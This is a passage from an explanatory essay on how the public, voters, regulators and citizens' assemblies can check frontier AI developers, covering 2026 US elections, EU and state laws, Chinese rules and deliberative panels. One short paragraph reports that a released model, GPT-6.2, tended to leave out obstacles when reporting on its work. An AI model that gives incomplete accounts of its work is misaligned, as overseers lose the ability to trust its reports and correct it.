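Australia's robodebt scandal shows how public pressure can help expose a faulty automated system. The government used an automated scheme to demand money from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. According to Cohen and Suzor, complaints, a whistleblower, social media campaigns, press coverage, class actions and official investigations that ended in a Royal Commission all helped expose the scheme's errors and illegality. No single channel was enough, and many people suffered before the scheme stopped.

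Cohen and Suzor set out three conditions for effective challenges, the first of which is the ability to organise. Existing rights mostly help individuals, for example by letting someone appeal after a website removes her post. Courts often require proof of a specific injury, which makes it hard to challenge a danger before it causes harm. Cohen and Suzor suggest letting public interest groups negotiate rules with AI companies, and letting people pool control of their data in cooperatives that bargain on their behalf. Groups would qualify under published criteria instead of waiting for an invitation. These arrangements could reduce the problem Olson described, because one organisation could act for thousands of people who would never sue on their own.

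The second condition is a separation of powers, in which several people or bodies can check one another. They need protection from dismissal, because companies have often ignored their own advisers or disbanded advisory bodies. Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council after a change of ownership. Members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company failed to consult them about plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools.

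The third is information that the company doesn't control. Cohen and Suzor propose public databases of AI incidents, independent auditors who sell no other services to the companies they check, and a right to request documents, similar to freedom of information laws for governments. Without these, an outsider who wanted to challenge a release would have to rely mainly on the developer's account of its tests.

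Cohen and Suzor don't think everyone should be able to challenge every decision. One reason to set criteria for who can bring a challenge is that a competitor could use one to delay a better product. Timing is a harder problem, because no court order can undo the release of a model's weights. A fixed period for objections before each release would help, but it would delay useful models as well as dangerous ones.

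## Elected governments, regulators and one-party states

A vote is the only formal power most people have over an AI company, and it is indirect. The winners have to pass a law, an agency has to apply it, inspectors have to notice when a company breaks it, and the penalty has to be worth avoiding. If any of these steps fails, the company can carry on as before. In November 2026, Americans who wanted tighter control of AI elected many candidates who had promised it, but a month later they still had no federal law.

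### What American voters wanted

AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, surveyed Americans about AI in September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents the results, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives more of the figures. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a second survey from the same month. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that NBC also asked people about AI as they voted.

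| Poll | Who answered | Question, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September | US adults | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| AP-NORC, September | US adults | How important is it that the government keeps AI under human control? | "Extremely" or "very" important: about 80% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 US adults, margin of error 2.5 points | Should AI development slow down or stop, and should the government restrict or promote it? | Slow down, but very few said stop; more chose restrict than promote |
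| NBC exit poll, November | Voters | Will AI do society more harm or more good? | More harm: two-thirds |

The AP-NORC question about human control includes no trade-off, so it is easy to agree with. In the CBS News poll, most people said the United States must develop AI faster than China, although they also wanted development to slow down, so a politician can quote the poll in support of either position. None of these questions was about a particular law, such as one requiring developers to get permission before a release. The polls are therefore good evidence that people want restraint, but not that they support any specific bill.

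AP-NORC also found that 67% of adults disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI, but that few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Voters who see no difference between the parties can't use their votes to choose an AI policy.

### Whether the elections turned on AI

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In one exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports. (Crowell & Moring is a law firm.)

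That question combined two issues. A person may object to a data centre, a warehouse of computers that uses a lot of electricity, because of her power bill and have no opinion about frontier models. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reported shortly before the election that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. Both findings can be right, since people who call an issue important when asked about it may still put prices or health care first.

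*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats in Texas, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania who campaigned on unease about data centres and won. It also mentions a strong national swing against Republicans, which carried Democrats to victory even in South Carolina. AI as a campaign issue probably helped these candidates, but nobody has shown that it decided the results.

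Voters had the most direct effect on data centres. NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted to restrict them. Those voters made the decision themselves rather than through a legislature, but a city can only decide what gets built there. A developer can put its computers somewhere else and release the same model.

The AI industry paid for much of the campaigning on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Two rival networks of super PACs, political funds that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, spent heavily on the issue. Leading the Future, whose donors include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First wants stricter rules and gets part of its money from Anthropic.

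NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed won (59%), compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48 (85%), but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that, taken together, the AI and cryptocurrency groups spent most of their money in competitive races on candidates who lost.

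The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. He lost, although Public First spent $15 million for him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. His defeat could make other legislators nervous about proposing similar laws. But Leading the Future also lost a planned second donation of $25 million from Brockman, who dropped it because OpenAI's employees objected so strongly.

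The networks then changed tactics. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, tracked their spending as a backlash grew in both parties. By his count, as reported by HR NEWS, they put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. The spending also did not guarantee candidates' support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later endorsed the kind of state regulation the group's funders oppose.

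Business leaders can also lobby the president directly, which ordinary voters can't do. Lau and colleagues report that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell advanced chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. When Huang resigned during a scandal in November 2026, Trump lobbied Nvidia's directors, and they reinstated him after 11 days.

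### What the federal government did

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists what each company promised:

- controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities and stop them from getting into systems they shouldn't reach
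- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports.

The accord is voluntary. Trump calls it "morally binding", and El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes that it seems to have no legal force. At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire auditors and form the internal teams by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and said they would aim to have the board committees meet by then. These deadlines make it easier to check whether a company has kept its word. But each company chooses its own auditor, sets its own standards and faces no fine for missing a deadline.

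Promises among competitors also carry a legal risk. The signatories said they would meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies under competition law for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development. A statute requiring every developer to slow down would avoid that problem.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Congress has given it no powers (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. According to Stan (2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), it commissioned a study of AI's risks and planned a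 system for companies to report hacks and other incidents, but discussed no new laws or rules.

The Force is supposed to hear from consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies. The Force's leaders serve at the president's pleasure, so in selectorate theory's terms those groups are outside the winning coalition. Trump can't run for a third term, so voters who dislike his AI policy can vote against his party but not against him.

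The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has more power than the Super Intelligence Force. It can demand documents and take a company to court for deceiving the public, so it could in principle act against a developer that broke a published safety promise. But it generally can't fine a company for a first deception, only for breaking a specific rule or an earlier order. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the commission was investigating AI developers including OpenAI and Anthropic. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Force, whose job includes keeping America ahead in AI.

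Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in the summer. It would make developers of the largest models report incidents and submit to independent audits. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring. That power would cover the internal systems that Stix and colleagues worry about. Other bills go further, including one from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until Congress had created an agency to oversee it.

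The new Democratic majorities can't pass any of these alone. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so the 56 Democrats need four Republicans. Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of each house. Even if every Democrat voted in favor, that would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. According to NDTV Profit, lobbying groups likewise need far fewer allies to stop a law than to pass one. The majority can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's consent, and its leaders have promised many of both.

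### Laws that carry penalties

The European Union and several American states have laws with penalties for frontier AI developers. The laws differ in who can start a case and how large the penalties can be.

| Law | Who can bring a case | Largest penalty | How a developer can fight it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | Appeal to the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or raise the fine |
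| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | The state's attorney general | $1 million per violation | Defend the case in court before any penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The state's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Defend the case in court before any penalty |

The Commission has been able to enforce the European rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can act on its own initiative. A panel of independent scientists can also send it a formal alert about a dangerous model, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer.

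A developer can appeal against too much regulation, but an ordinary person who wants more of it has a much weaker position. She can complain to a national authority, but only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models. If the Commission does nothing, she will rarely be able to challenge that in the EU's courts, which usually hear only people whom a decision affects directly and individually.

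California's law works mainly through disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Members of the public can report incidents too, and the law protects employees who warn the authorities. The state can't block a release. A company with annual sales of $20 billion takes in enough to cover a $1 million fine in less than half an hour, so the embarrassment of a court case may matter more to it. Under the European rules, the same company could be fined $600 million.

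New York's legislature voted for penalties of up to $10 million, and up to $30 million for later violations, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down to $1 million and $3 million before she signed the law. Illinois requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring. This helps with a weakness of the other state laws, under which inspectors rely on companies' reports and may never hear about an incident that a company misses or hides. An auditor can find a fault before anyone has reported an accident.

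The state laws have one democratic advantage over the European law. Californians, New Yorkers and Illinoisans elect their attorneys general, so they can vote out one who never brings a case. Europeans have no vote on the Commission's officials. Their governments nominate the Commission's members, and the European Parliament approves them.

Companies and the Trump administration have tried to replace or override the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts that senators voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under this pressure, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the original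 law, but no court had ruled yet. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In November 2026, Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI legislation, won a seat in Congress.

The industry has a reasonable argument for a single national law. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told the panel that Keith covered that some states require websites to check users' ages while restricting the data they could use for this. Such conflicts are especially expensive for small companies. But a single national standard can be weak or strict. As first written, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for audits, incident reports and risk disclosure.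 Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, is rewriting it so that stronger state laws would stay in force. Her Republican co-author hasn't agreed to the changes.

### How China makes its rules

China's leaders need fewer people to agree before they make a rule, and they make some rules quickly. On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that generate text or images for the public. It took comments for a month and issued the final version with six other agencies in July. The rules took effect on 15 August. The EU's AI Act took about three years to get from proposal to adoption, and another two years passed before the Commission could fine the developer of a general-purpose model.

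The Cyberspace Administration is a state agency and also the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs, but it also consults outsiders. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes how academics, journalists and companies influenced earlier rules. Officials writing rules on faked videos adopted the neutral term "deep synthesis", which the technology company Tencent had promoted in place of "deepfake". After a magazine exposed in 2020 how delivery apps pushed couriers to ride dangerously, the government included protections for such workers in its rules on algorithms.

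Companies also got much of what they wanted in 2023. The draft required the output of generative AI to be true and accurate, while the final rules call for providers to take effective measures to make it more accurate. The final rules also exempt research and any system that the developer doesn't offer to the public in mainland China.

None of these people can remove the officials they advise. The Central Committee, with about 200 full members, formally elects the Party's top leaders, and in practice Xi needs the support of senior figures in the Party, the army and the security services. Wealth doesn't put someone in that group. In November 2020 regulators stopped Ant Group's stock-market listing of about $37 billion, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. A Chinese company can challenge an agency in court, but the judges answer to the Party too.

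The government has regulated fastest where AI could spread information to large numbers of people. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A technical standard from February 2024 called for a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of legitimate ones. Officials have relied more on guidance than on such exact tests to address the danger that people lose control of an AI system. The generative AI rules also exempt research and internal use, so they don't cover a powerful model that a company uses only internally. A general AI law appeared in the government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in the plan for 2025.

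### What coalition size explains

China's early attention to political content fits selectorate theory well, because it protects the leaders' hold on power. Its treatment of companies also fits the theory, since China lets them grow as long as they don't challenge the leadership.

Other facts fit less well. China had binding national rules for chatbots by August 2023. The United States, whose president needs tens of millions of votes to win office, still had no comparable federal law in December 2026. The Chinese rules also protect couriers and children, whose support no Chinese leader formally needs. One explanation is that leaders fear revolt, as in Oman. Another is that a government can want safe products because they help the economy.

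The American failure has more to do with vetoes than with coalition size. The House, 60 senators and a president who want different things are veto players in Tsebelis's sense. Selectorate theory mostly treats a government as one leader who can deliver whatever her supporters want. It also assumes that supporters know what they are getting. A voter can see a new hospital but not a cyberattack that a safety rule prevented, so she may not reward the politician who passed the rule.

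Europe is a further complication because the European Commission has the strongest powers over frontier models of any body described here, yet its president needs a much smaller coalition than an American president does. After national leaders nominate her, she needs the votes of 361 of the 720 members of the European Parliament. Those members depend on voters in turn, which makes W hard to state. Three governments are far too few to test the theory, but they suggest that a large coalition produces safety rules only if its representatives can get past the people with vetoes.

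### Whether democracies need new bodies for AI

If voters have so little influence on AI companies through elections, one response is to create new ways for the public to take part. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues against the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment.

Himmelreich's first objection is about legitimacy. People are entitled to a justification, and usually a say, when someone exercises political authority over them, as a state does when it makes laws. He doubts that developing AI generally creates the same entitlement, since a company that sells a translation program, for example, doesn't govern anyone.

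He also thinks new bodies would duplicate existing ones. Democracies already have legislatures, courts and agencies that can govern AI. A hospital that wants to use AI to decide which patients to see first is already subject to health regulators, discrimination law and the courts, and a separate public panel on AI might only add another step to the process.

Participation also takes free time and confidence, which some people have more of than others. Someone with two jobs probably won't attend. A body that considers only AI may also overlook what its recommendations would take from other causes. Its members might ask for an expensive inspection scheme without having to decide which clinic loses the money, whereas a legislature has to fund inspections and clinics from the same budget.

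Himmelreich doesn't think current institutions are good enough. He wants to make the agencies and executives that carry out policy more democratic, instead of adding participation outside them.

The usual reply is that those institutions are too slow or captured by industry, and the events of 2026 support part of it. OpenAI planned, cancelled and replaced a frontier model within a few months, while Congress debated one bill. The firms most affected by regulation paid for campaigns on both sides of the election. Himmelreich's point about legitimacy also looks weaker for bystanders such as the Australian patients.

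But a new body can have the same faults. A company can dissolve an advisory panel more easily than a lobby can dissolve an agency, and the small groups that Olson described can organise to influence a panel too. A panel has no power to fine a developer or inspect its computers unless a law or contract grants it. Anyone who thinks Congress is too captured to regulate AI has to explain why Congress would give a panel those powers.

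Himmelreich's claim of duplication is strongest in Europe, where the Commission can already order a model off the market, and weakest in the United States, where no federal agency has clear authority over a release. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model, but the secretary answers to the president, who might not want the power used. In that case, a public panel with the right to demand a formal review would add something that existing institutions lack.

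## Citizens' assemblies and other randomly chosen panels

A lottery can choose the members of a public panel on AI without an election and without letting a company select them. Sortition means choosing the members of a body by lottery, usually balanced to match the population. Ancient Athens filled most of its public offices this way, and many countries still pick jurors at random. A citizens' assembly is a panel chosen by sortition that hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations or decisions.

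Members of an assembly don't owe favours to campaign donors. Claudia Chwalisz, founder of the democracy organisation DemNext, argues in Denizen's podcast episode *Citizens' Assemblies* that members concentrate on the public good because they can't be re-elected. For the same reason, voters can't punish them for a bad decision, which matters more if the panel has real power.

### From the invitation to the vote

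Suppose a regulator wants 100 people to advise on how much risk of a serious cyberattack is acceptable when a company releases a model. It writes to 10,000 people picked at random, and 400 say they would take part. It then chooses 100 of them by a second lottery, with quotas that make the panel match the population in features such as age, sex, region and education.

Quotas give volunteers unequal chances. If 240 of the 400 volunteers have degrees, but only 35% of the population does, the lottery takes 35 graduates and 65 others. A graduate volunteer then has a 15% chance of a place, compared with 41% for a non-graduate. Organisers accept this because an equal lottery among the volunteers would produce a panel of about 60% graduates. They also often pay members and cover travel and childcare, which helps people who couldn't otherwise afford to come.

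The lottery also depends on the people who run it. Ireland's assembly discovered in 2018 that a recruiter had found seven members through personal contacts instead of at random.

Members then spend several days or weekends learning about the subject. They read a briefing, then hear from and question experts and interested groups. Between hearings they talk in groups of perhaps eight or ten, with a facilitator who stops the most confident people from dominating. Finally they draft recommendations, then amend and vote on them.

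Whoever writes the question and the briefing can influence the result. A panel that is asked how companies should release powerful models may never discuss whether they should release them at all. If developers supply most of the experts, members may hear a lot about the medical benefits of AI and little about break-ins. Organisers can reduce this danger by having people from opposing sides approve the briefing, publishing all the evidence, and letting members call their own witnesses or change the question. Someone still has to choose who approves the briefing, so some of this influence remains.

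After the vote, the regulator may be committed to reading the recommendations, answering each one in public, putting them to a wider vote or carrying them out. If it promised only to read them, the assembly is at L1 on the Democracy Levels scale, however well it worked.

Many of the panels on AI have used a related method, Deliberative Polling, which James Fishkin of Stanford University developed in the late 1980s. Democracy Technologies reports that organisers have used it in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions. Like assembly members, participants get a briefing, talk in small groups and question experts, but they don't write recommendations together. Instead, they answer the same survey before and after deliberating, and the researchers report how their views changed. Because the survey fixes the options in advance, participants have less control over the agenda than assembly members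 do.

### How well 100 people can represent a country

Even a perfect lottery produces some panels that differ from the population by chance. If everyone is equally likely to be picked and everyone picked takes part, about 95 panels in 100 will fall within this distance of the true figure:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here n is the size of the panel and p is the share of the population that holds a view. When p is one half, the margin is about 10 percentage points for a panel of 100 people and about 3 points for a panel of 1,000, so making the panel ten times as large reduces the margin by only about two-thirds.

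| Panel size | Margin | Chance that under half the panel agrees when 55% of the public does | Chance that a group forming 1% of the public has no member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±10 points | 13% | 37% |
| 150 | ±8 points | 9% | 22% |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | Under 0.1% | Almost zero |

A panel of 100 is a reasonable guide to public opinion when opinion is lopsided, but a poor one when it is closely divided. Quotas make the panel match the public on the features they cover, and may make it more accurate on opinions correlated with those features. The figures describe members' opinions when they arrive. An assembly exists partly to let people change their minds, so its final vote is an estimate of what the public would think after the same discussion, which nobody can check directly.

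Refusals are a bigger problem than chance. Suppose the public is evenly split on strict AI rules, and so are the 10,000 people invited to join a panel. If 6% of supporters and 2% of opponents accept, there will be 300 supporters and 100 opponents to choose from, and a panel drawn from them will be about 75% in favour. A panel of 1,000 recruited in the same way would also be about 75% in favour, with a margin of error of 3 points, even though public support is 50%.

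Quotas for age and education remove this bias only if those traits explain why supporters were keener to come. Organisers can also ask about the subject on the reply form and balance the panel on the answers, as Climate Assembly UK did with concern about climate change in 2020. That works if they have a good survey of public opinion on the subject, and if the people who reply are otherwise like the people who don't.

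### What happened to the recommendations in Ireland and France

Ireland can change its constitution only by referendum. In 2012 its parliament set up a Constitutional Convention of 66 randomly chosen citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. The government could reject any recommendation, but it promised to respond to each one within four months and, if it accepted one, to say when a referendum would follow.

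In 2013, 79% of the convention voted for same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in 2015. An assembly of 99 citizens and a judge then spent five weekends on abortion. It recommended much more liberal rules than most politicians had expected, and in 2018 voters removed the constitutional ban by 66% to 34%.

One Project credits Ireland's assemblies with breaking decades of political deadlock on both subjects. They probably did break the deadlock among politicians, who could point to the assemblies when they called the referendums. It is less clear that the assemblies changed public opinion, since polls had shown majority support for same-sex marriage before the convention met.

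Irish voters have also rejected proposals that began in these bodies. On the day they approved same-sex marriage, 73% voted against letting people under 35 run for president, an idea the convention had narrowly supported. A later assembly wanted the constitution to oblige the state to support care. The government put weaker wording to voters in 2024, and 74% rejected it. A referendum therefore partly addresses the complaint that nobody can remove assembly members, because voters can reject what the members propose.

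France's Citizens' Convention for Climate had 150 members, who met from October 2019 to June 2020. Their task was to find ways to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. President Emmanuel Macron had promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulations.

The convention made 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three, and ministers and parliament then dropped or weakened many others. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights on routes where a train took less than four hours, but the 2021 law set the limit at two and a half. Macron also promised a referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution, but it never took place because the two houses of parliament couldn't agree on the wording. In early 2021, members rated the government's handling of their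 work 3.3 out of 10 on average.

Macron promised more than the Irish government had, but he couldn't deliver it alone, because the French parliament could block the proposals and had promised nothing. The Irish assemblies also had an easier task on marriage and abortion, where each proposal ended in a single yes-or-no question and no industry stood to lose much money. Rules for releasing AI models look more like the French case. They would need many technical provisions, and some of the world's richest companies would have months to lobby against them after the assembly ended.

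*AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that researchers focus too much on temporary panels and too little on lasting democratic publics. Ireland's experience supports this point, since campaigners there had worked on marriage and abortion for years and were still there to campaign in the referendums.

### Panels on AI so far

Meta has commissioned several Deliberative Polls with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In the first, in 2022, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed harassment in virtual reality, according to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. The lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024) describes an October 2023 poll in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered how chatbots should treat their users. If each country supplied a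 quarter of the participants, the margin of error for one country would be about 5 percentage points, even with perfect random sampling.

The 2024 forum was about how AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, should behave. It had 887 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, according to Meta's *Community Forums*, so Landemore is wrong to say it had more than 1,000. In November 2025 Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for a forum of 503 people in India and the United States, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*. Another forum that month covered AI glasses and similar devices. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) compared that forum's participants with a control group of people who answered the surveys but didn't take part.

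A control group matters because participants' opinions can change for reasons other than the discussion. If support for a rule rises from 50% to 62% among participants and from 50% to 56% in the control group, the discussion accounts for about 6 of the 12 points. News coverage between the two surveys could explain the rest.

Siu (2025) reports in *Let the Public Govern AI* that participants in these forums tended to accept new uses of chatbots as long as companies properly informed users. The forums' effect on Meta is harder to find. When Meta published the 2023 results, Broxmeyer (2024) said in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that the company was sharing them so that other companies, researchers and governments could benefit. Sharing the results is useful, but it doesn't commit Meta to anything. Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford lab, worked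 on the 2023 forum. Almost two years later, when journalists reported on Meta's internal AI guidelines, she complained that small groups often decide such rules "behind closed doors".

Taiwan's government consulted a panel about a decision it had to make. In March 2024 its digital ministry, then under Audrey Tang, texted 200,000 random phone numbers. About 450 of the people who replied, selected to match the population, met online in groups of about ten. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* lists the event as a Deliberative Poll on using AI to protect the integrity of information. Participants strongly supported requiring platforms to check who was paying for advertisements, because swindlers were using faked videos of famous people to sell bogus investments. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms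 to make these checks.

Legislators might have passed that law anyway, because the scams were already a scandal. But the timing gave the panel a much better chance of influence than Meta's participants had. The same officials asked the panel the question, received its answer and helped write the bill.

In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a national poll in the United States on the proposals in Colorado's AI law. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, again with control groups. The margin of error is about 7 points for 202 people and about 14 for 52. Nobody had promised to follow the poll, so Coloradans who wanted the original law had no commitment to enforce when the state weakened the law seven months later.

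Canada's assemblies on democratic expression, held from 2020 to 2022, got further. They called for a digital services regulator, an ombudsperson and openness about automated decisions, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. A 2024 government bill would have created a regulator and an ombudsperson, but it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

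Global panels remain rare. *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) describes one, a Global Citizens' Assembly of 100 people chosen by lottery, which spent more than 40 hours on climate and food before the COP30 climate talks of November 2025. Tim Davies, who works at the campaign group Connected by Data, wants a similar assembly on AI. He also reports that a coalition of governments, UN agencies and others plans Deliberative Polls on AI in more than 100 countries.

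### Questions that suit an assembly

*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should and Should Not Decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that assemblies are good at deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and at judging afterwards whether an institution acted properly. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical failure or choosing an emergency response, because those tasks need speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes secrecy. An assembly can still set limits on emergency powers in advance.

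OpenAI's training incident of September 2026 shows how this could work. An assembly could have decided in advance which kinds of behaviour require staff to stop a training run. Staff could then have stopped the run, and a later assembly could have reviewed whether OpenAI restarted it too soon. The later assembly could also have considered whether OpenAI should have released GPT-6.2 in November, even though the model tended to leave out obstacles when reporting on its work.

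### An assembly on the pace of frontier AI

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist who argues that diverse groups can reason better than experts, and Tang is now Taiwan's cyber ambassador. They base their case on a game-theory explanation of why the United States and China keep racing.

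Landemore and Tang think the AI race is a stag hunt. Many people describe it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, which comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and then the others go hungry. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter chases the hare only if he doubts that the others will stay. The stag stands for a slowdown long enough to make frontier AI safe, and the hare stands for the lead one country gains by racing.

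Invented payoffs show the difference. Each number is what a government gets from its own choice, given what its rival does.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Government races | 3 | 2 |

If the government is sure its rival will slow down, slowing down is worth 4 and racing is worth 3. If it is sure the rival will race, slowing down is worth 0 and racing is worth 2. If it thinks the rival will slow down with probability q, slowing down is worth 4q and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2, so slowing down is better only when q is above two-thirds. Better monitoring could raise the government's estimate of q from 50% to 80% and lead it to slow down without anyone forcing it.

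Suppose that racing while the rival slows down is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is now better whatever the rival does, so the government would race even if it trusted its rival completely. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and getting both sides to slow down requires penalties as well as trust.

The US and Chinese governments' reactions to Dario Amodei's September 2026 call for a slower pace give some discouraging evidence. President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, and his adviser David Sacks told the companies they could slow down on their own, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026). China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition", partly because Amodei had also asked Washington to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

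These statements fit a stag hunt between governments that distrust each other, but they fit a prisoner's dilemma equally well. They could also come from a leader who thinks the danger is exaggerated. He sees little value in a shared slowdown, perhaps 2 instead of 4 in the table, so he races even if he is sure his rival won't. Watching the rival more closely wouldn't change his mind, though better evidence of danger might. The stag-hunt argument therefore works only once both governments take the risk seriously.

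Landemore and Tang say that the way out is assurance, which requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could do some of the verification. But the companies engage those evaluators and set the risk thresholds they use, so a rival government has little reason to trust them. An independent assembly could be a more credible witness.

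The members couldn't inspect a model, so they would depend on evaluators too. They could add a judgement by people with no stake in either side's lead. For Beijing and Washington to believe that judgement, the assembly would need members from both countries who could speak freely, and China's government controls whether anyone can run an honest lottery there. An American president might find it hard to accept a panel of 100 that matched the world's population, because it would have about 17 members from China and four from the United States.

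Time is another difficulty, as Landemore herself has recognised. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published shortly before her essay with Tang, she wrote that a worldwide process ending in a global assembly would be right if we had a few years. Because we may not, she proposed starting with a quick online consultation. A panel that took a year to organise couldn't judge each new model, but it could still be useful if it set general conditions for slowing down and left others to apply them.

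It also could not make anyone obey. Landemore compares the force of a global AI constitution to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments and campaigners invoke. She admits that many countries that signed the declaration violate it every day. Violations are a bigger threat to a slowdown than to human rights, because if one country breaks the slowdown, the others may give up on it.

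An older idea would give an assembly more direct power. Democracy Without Borders describes a proposal by Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas to add an assembly of people from around the world to OpenAI's board, or to replace the appointed directors with one. The members would then belong to the winning coalition, because the chief executive would need their support to keep the job. Choosing them by lottery would also stop the chief executive from filling the board with loyalists. But OpenAI would have to agree to the change, which would bind only OpenAI.

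### A council that chooses constitutions for AI models

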